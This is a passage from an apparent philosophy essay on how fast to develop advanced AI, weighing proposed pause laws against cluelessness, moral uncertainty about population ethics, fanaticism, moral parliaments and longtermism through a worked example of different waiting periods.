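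A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It has little chance of passing. The pause would have no fixed end date, so its length would depend on how quickly officials wrote the rules. Congress could repeal even the permanent ban, but the repeal would not help people who had died before it.

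A California state senator introduced a newer proposal, SB 27, on 8 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) explains that from April 2027 the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can spend on AI research and development. It would also impose a waiting period after each change to a new model. During that time, a developer could test the model and offer it to customers, but couldn't use it to automate its own AI research. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

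Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They think it might, quite optimistically, gain about a year. The waiting period is an interesting compromise because society could keep learning from the public's use of a model while research toward the next one slowed. But the bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could avoid the limits by doing their research with smaller models.

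## Choosing a pace when effects and moral theories are both uncertain

A law that slowed AI research by a year would change who is born, during that year and in every later generation, and nobody can foresee what those people would do. A planner who could foresee everything would still have to decide whose lives count. In the running example, the recommended wait is eight months under one moral theory and 29 years under another.

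### Effects that nobody can foresee

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that effects we can't foresee undermine consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, his argument starts from the claim that acts which affect who exists have massive effects that we can't know. Many important acts affect who exists, and a great many trivial acts help to cause them. The effects we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If an act's rightness depends on all its effects, Lenman thinks, consequentialism can't guide us.

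In *Cluelessness*, Greaves rejects two easy replies: that the effects of an act die away, and that its good and bad effects will cancel out. As Parfit noted, changes in who exists don't diminish as they spread. Random effects also rarely cancel exactly. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total would on average be about 80 units from zero, and further with more effects.

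Greaves replies instead that we should choose by expected value, which depends on our evidence and not on how things turn out. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. Since we have no more reason to believe one possibility than the other, we should consider them equally likely, and they make no difference to the comparison.

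Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, the principle that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, it seems to give red a probability of one half when the options are red and not red, but a much smaller probability when they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but points out that researchers rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials. That seems a good enough defence here, since it would be bizarre to be 90% confident that helping the woman, rather than ignoring her, would produce the dictator.

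The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Lenman's paper, adds that distant consequences could matter even if we can't track them.

### Is a decision about pace different?

Greaves calls the old woman's case "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cases, we have some reasons to expect one option's hidden effects to be systematically better, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few.

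A decision about pace involves both simple and complex uncertainty. The uncertainty about how it reshuffles births is simple, because any story in which an early release leads to the birth of a future tyrant has an equally plausible counterpart in which a late release does. The uncertainty about its effects on institutions is complex. A pause gives safety researchers more time, but it might also drive development into secret or military laboratories. These competing arguments rest on different evidence, so we can't assume that they balance.

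Suppose again that a pause might lead to a careless release. After ten years of waiting, the risk is 7% if the release is careful and 40% if it is careless, and our evidence is compatible with any probability of carelessness from 20% to 60%. Waiting then gives humanity between an 86% and a 73% chance of success, while releasing now gives 80%.

Greaves explores the idea that in such cases we should have a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. On a liberal rule, we may choose an option unless some alternative is better under every assignment in the set, so the society may wait or release now. On a restrictive rule, we may choose an option only if no alternative is better under any assignment, so the society may do neither. The restrictive rule is of little use to a society that must do one or the other. The liberal rule is more sensible, but it doesn't help the society choose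 a pace in this case.

A sceptic would tell the society to use its best estimate. If that is 30%, waiting gives an 83% chance of success and is the better choice. Whether or not it does so, the society has a strong reason to find out how well it could enforce a pause. If it could rule out probabilities above 39%, waiting would be better on every remaining estimate.

In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) is more optimistic about predicting consequences, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to turn out better. This argument is harder to apply to a transformative technology, which a society may release only once. By contrast, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

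### Weighing moral theories by their probability

Now suppose the society knows the effects of each delay but is unsure which population ethics is correct. It could treat this like any other uncertainty. For each option, it would multiply the value each theory assigns by its credence (degree of confidence) in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

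Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, apply this method to a sacrifice that would reduce the risk of extinction. They suppose that:

- humanity will last another million years on average, with seven billion people born per century;
- the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000.

The expected future contains 70 trillion lives, so the reduction in risk is worth 700 million of them. The sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. With a 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the person-affecting view, the expected gain and loss are equal. With any higher credence in the total view, the society should make the sacrifice.

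We can do the same for the running example. If we wait 29 years instead of eight months, people now alive lose about 3.4 trillion expected years of life. The longer wait also raises the chance of a successful future by about 15 percentage points, which is worth roughly 1,000 trillion years of life if that future has the size Greaves and Ord assume. Even at a 1% credence, that gain counts as 10 trillion years, about three times the loss. The 29-year wait is better than the eight-month one at any credence above about one in 300.

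A planner can also choose something in between. The table shows the best wait if the planner puts the rest of their credence in the view that only existing people count.

| Credence in the total view | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months |
| 0.1% | 5 years |
| 1% | 18 years |
| 10% | 27 years |
| 100% | 29 years |

These figures use Bostrom's basic death rate of 2.5% a year. With a more realistic rate, a view that counts only existing people already favours waiting about a decade, so a small credence in the total view would change the answer less. The answer would also change less if humanity faces continuing dangers and will probably last only a few centuries.

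Greaves and Ord prove that as the possible future population grows, the total view eventually "overpowers" the average view, variable value views and person-affecting views, however low our credence in it. Strictly, the view that prevails is a critical-level view, which combines the total view with any other critical-level views we give credence to. For example, a 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a critical level of 10 have the same effect as a 50% credence in a critical level of 2. If most later lives fell below this combined level, we would have to count humanity's survival as a loss under this method.

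Views other than the total view can also have unlimited stakes, as Rozendal (2019) notes in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*. On an asymmetric view that gives weight only to bad lives, a larger future can be worse without limit. But suppose that one later life in a thousand is miserable, and that each miserable life is as bad as ten good lives are good. The asymmetric view then has about a hundredth as much at stake as the total view, so our credence in it would have to be about a hundred times as high for it to outweigh the total view.

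### Is there a common unit?

So far we have assumed that a year of life for someone now alive has the same value on both theories. This assumption is natural when two theories agree about what is good for people and disagree only about which people count. Comparing the total view with the average view is much harder.

Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare level 50 with sixteen at level 25. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so it seems better overall if we give the two views equal credence. But we could multiply all the average view's numbers by a million without changing how it ranks populations, and then the smaller population would come out better. Some philosophers conclude that numbers from different moral theories can't be compared, in which case the method of weighting theories by credence fails.

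One response is to rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is 1 on each, which prevents the total view from winning just because the future is large. Suppose the society is choosing between releasing now and waiting eight months, ten years or 29 years. With a 1% credence in the total view, it should wait eight months. With a 40% credence, it should wait ten years, because that option does fairly well on both theories.

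But the answer depends on which options we include. If we add the option of never releasing the technology, the best choice at 40% credence changes from ten years to eight months, although both theories rank "never" last. The new option widens the gap between best and worst on each theory, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the other options by a different amount for each theory. We could avoid this by scaling the theories over every possible option, but nobody has precisely defined that set.

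The common unit therefore seems better for comparing the total view with the view that only existing people count. Someone who moves from one to the other hasn't changed their mind about how much a year of life is worth to the person who lives it.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

The more serious objection is that a tiny credence in one theory can determine the choice. If the future contains 10^24 people who each live for a century, a credence of about one in four trillion in the total view is enough to make waiting 29 years better than waiting eight months. Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Someone could exploit a fanatic by promising a large enough reward in exchange for their wallet, as long as the fanatic has the slightest credence that the promise is true.

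Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it is costly to avoid this. Start with one good life for certain. Replace it with a 99% chance of ten good lives, then a 98% chance of a hundred, each time lowering the probability by a hundredth of itself and multiplying the reward by ten. Every step looks like an improvement. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of winning is one in a trillion. We must then choose between three unattractive positions:

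- The final gamble is better than the certain life, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless.
- At some step, no reward, however large, would justify a tiny extra risk of getting nothing, which they call timid.
- Every step is an improvement but the last gamble isn't better than the first, so "better than" isn't transitive.

Suppose the society adopts a timid rule of ignoring any credence below one in a million. In the huge future just described, the society would wait 29 years if its credence in the total view were slightly above that threshold, but eight months if its credence were slightly below.

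Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless conclusion because the alternatives seem worse. Among other problems, avoiding fanaticism can make our choices depend on remote events that we can't affect. For example, if the total value of the world has an upper limit, how much an extra life adds depends on how close we already are to that limit. We might then need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding when to release the technology. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position that lets us either take or decline such gambles.

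A 1% credence isn't fanatical, however this dispute is settled. Greaves and Ord compare acting on it to insuring a house against a fire that has much less than a 1% chance. They think nobody who knows the current state of population ethics should be more than about 99% sure that the total and critical-level views are all false. That seems right, because every rival view has serious problems too. In the running example, delay also reduces the risk by many percentage points, not by one part in a trillion. The argument for a long wait becomes fanatical only if it depends on astronomical numbers to make up for a tiny credence or a tiny effect.

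### Favourite theories and moral parliaments

A planner who dislikes these calculations could act on the theory that seems most likely. With 60% credence in the view that only existing people count and 40% in the total view, the society would wait eight months. Greaves and Ord object that this approach can lead us to choose an option we are 90% sure is much worse, if the most likely theory has only 10% credence and the option is much worse according to all the others.

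The result also depends on how we count theories. Suppose the 60% consists of 35% in presentism and 25% in necessitarianism. If we treat these as separate theories, the total view becomes the most probable single theory and the recommended wait rises to 29 years. But presentists and necessitarians agree almost completely about pace, so it is hard to see why how we classify them should matter.

Bostrom has suggested imagining a moral parliament instead. Each theory is represented, in proportion to our credence in it, by delegates who negotiate about what to do. In one version, the delegates bargain as though a lottery would settle any disagreement, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the seats.

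With 60 seats for existing people and 40 for the total view, the lottery would give people now alive an average of 949 more years of life and humanity an 87.3% chance of success. A ten-year wait gives them 1,023 years and 92.1%, so both sides prefer it to the lottery. In fact, both would accept any wait between about five and 14 years. Here is what each method recommends:

| Method | 1% credence in the total view | 40% credence in the total view |
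|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 8 months | 8 months |
| Expected value with a common unit | 18 years | nearly 29 years |
| Expected value with equal ranges (four options) | 8 months | 10 years |
| Moral parliament | up to 2 years | 5 to 14 years |

The parliament is attractive because it gives a theory with few supporters some influence without letting it decide the outcome. But the parliament is a metaphor, so we have to choose its rules, and the results depend on them. If a simple majority decided, the 60 delegates would have no reason to compromise. If delegates could trade votes across many issues, those for the total view might give up nearly everything else for a longer delay, which would bring the outcome closer to 29 years.

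If the total view is right about the stakes, it would be a mistake to prefer the parliament for its seemingly moderate answers. The ten-year compromise would then give up four percentage points of humanity's chance of success for a much smaller gain to people now alive.

### Does the longtermist conclusion hold on every view?

Moral uncertainty would matter less here if the rival theories recommended the same policies. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the theories largely do so on the most important issues. Strong longtermism is the view that in our most important decisions, the best options are near-best for the far future and produce most of their benefit more than about a century from now.

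Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that reducing the risk of extinction supports this view only if it matters that more good lives exist. They therefore rely on another danger, that a superintelligent system or a dictator who controls one could rule badly for as long as civilisation lasts. A huge population would live in the far future either way, so this danger affects how well people live rather than whether they exist. They estimate that $100 of well-targeted spending against catastrophes from superintelligence does as much good as saving 100 lives, even if only 10^14 people are still to come, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 of bednets.

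We can test this by changing what happens after a failed release. Suppose 1,000 later people will live in any case, at level 8 after a success and level 2 after a failure. Waiting ten years raises their expected average level from 6.8 to about 7.6. This is an improvement according to the total, average and critical-level views, and according to any person-affecting view that compares different people, such as Meacham's.

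The narrow person-affecting view remains an exception even when the population is the same size, because different people would live in the two futures. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss this view as implausible. They point out that climate policy also changes who will be born, so if non-identity cancelled our duties to later people, governments would have almost no duty to limit climate change for those people's sake. This is a strong reply, but it makes their conclusion depend on a solution to the non-identity problem, so the conclusion isn't neutral between all the views.

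Greaves and MacAskill accept that the conclusion also fails if we discount later well-being at even a modest rate. But Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that moral theories that rule out longtermism whatever the facts have severe drawbacks. Wilkinson thinks critics would do better to dispute how much we can do for the far future.

Concern for the far future supports delay less strongly than it supports spending on safety. Greaves and MacAskill's argument excludes options that do more harm than good in the near future. On Bostrom's basic figures, the average living person loses about 23 years of life within the next century alone if release comes after 29 years instead of immediately. Someone could therefore accept everything Greaves and MacAskill say about funding safety research and still doubt that effects on the far future should determine when to release.

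### Keeping humanity's options open

People who disagree about population ethics might still agree to leave the decision to better-informed later generations. Humanity has to survive for those generations to work out which theory is right and act on it. Greaves and MacAskill make the related argument that a society unsure how to help the far future could fund research or save its money until it knows more.

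This argument can appeal even to someone who suspects that humanity's future will be bad. Suppose we think that future is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and that if it is bad, there is a 60% chance that later people will realise this and peacefully end it, making its value zero. The expected value of survival is then +3, whereas it would be zero if nobody could learn or change course.

But keeping humanity alive keeps a good choice available only if later people are able and willing to make it. If we were 90% sure that the future would be bad, survival would be worth −2.6 on the same assumptions. It would also be worth less if the people in power benefited from the bad future, or if a dictator could prevent anyone from ending it.

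A delay would also probably teach us little about ethics, including whether possible people count, though we should expect it to teach us far more about the technology. Philosophers have debated the non-identity problem for more than four decades without agreeing on an answer, so ten more years might leave our credences roughly where they are.

Keeping options open is hardest to accept as a reason for delay for people who will die during the wait. Humanity can still choose later, but a ninety-year-old with a few years left cannot wait for a long delay to end. If only existing people count, their options are the ones that matter, and a long delay permanently closes many of them.
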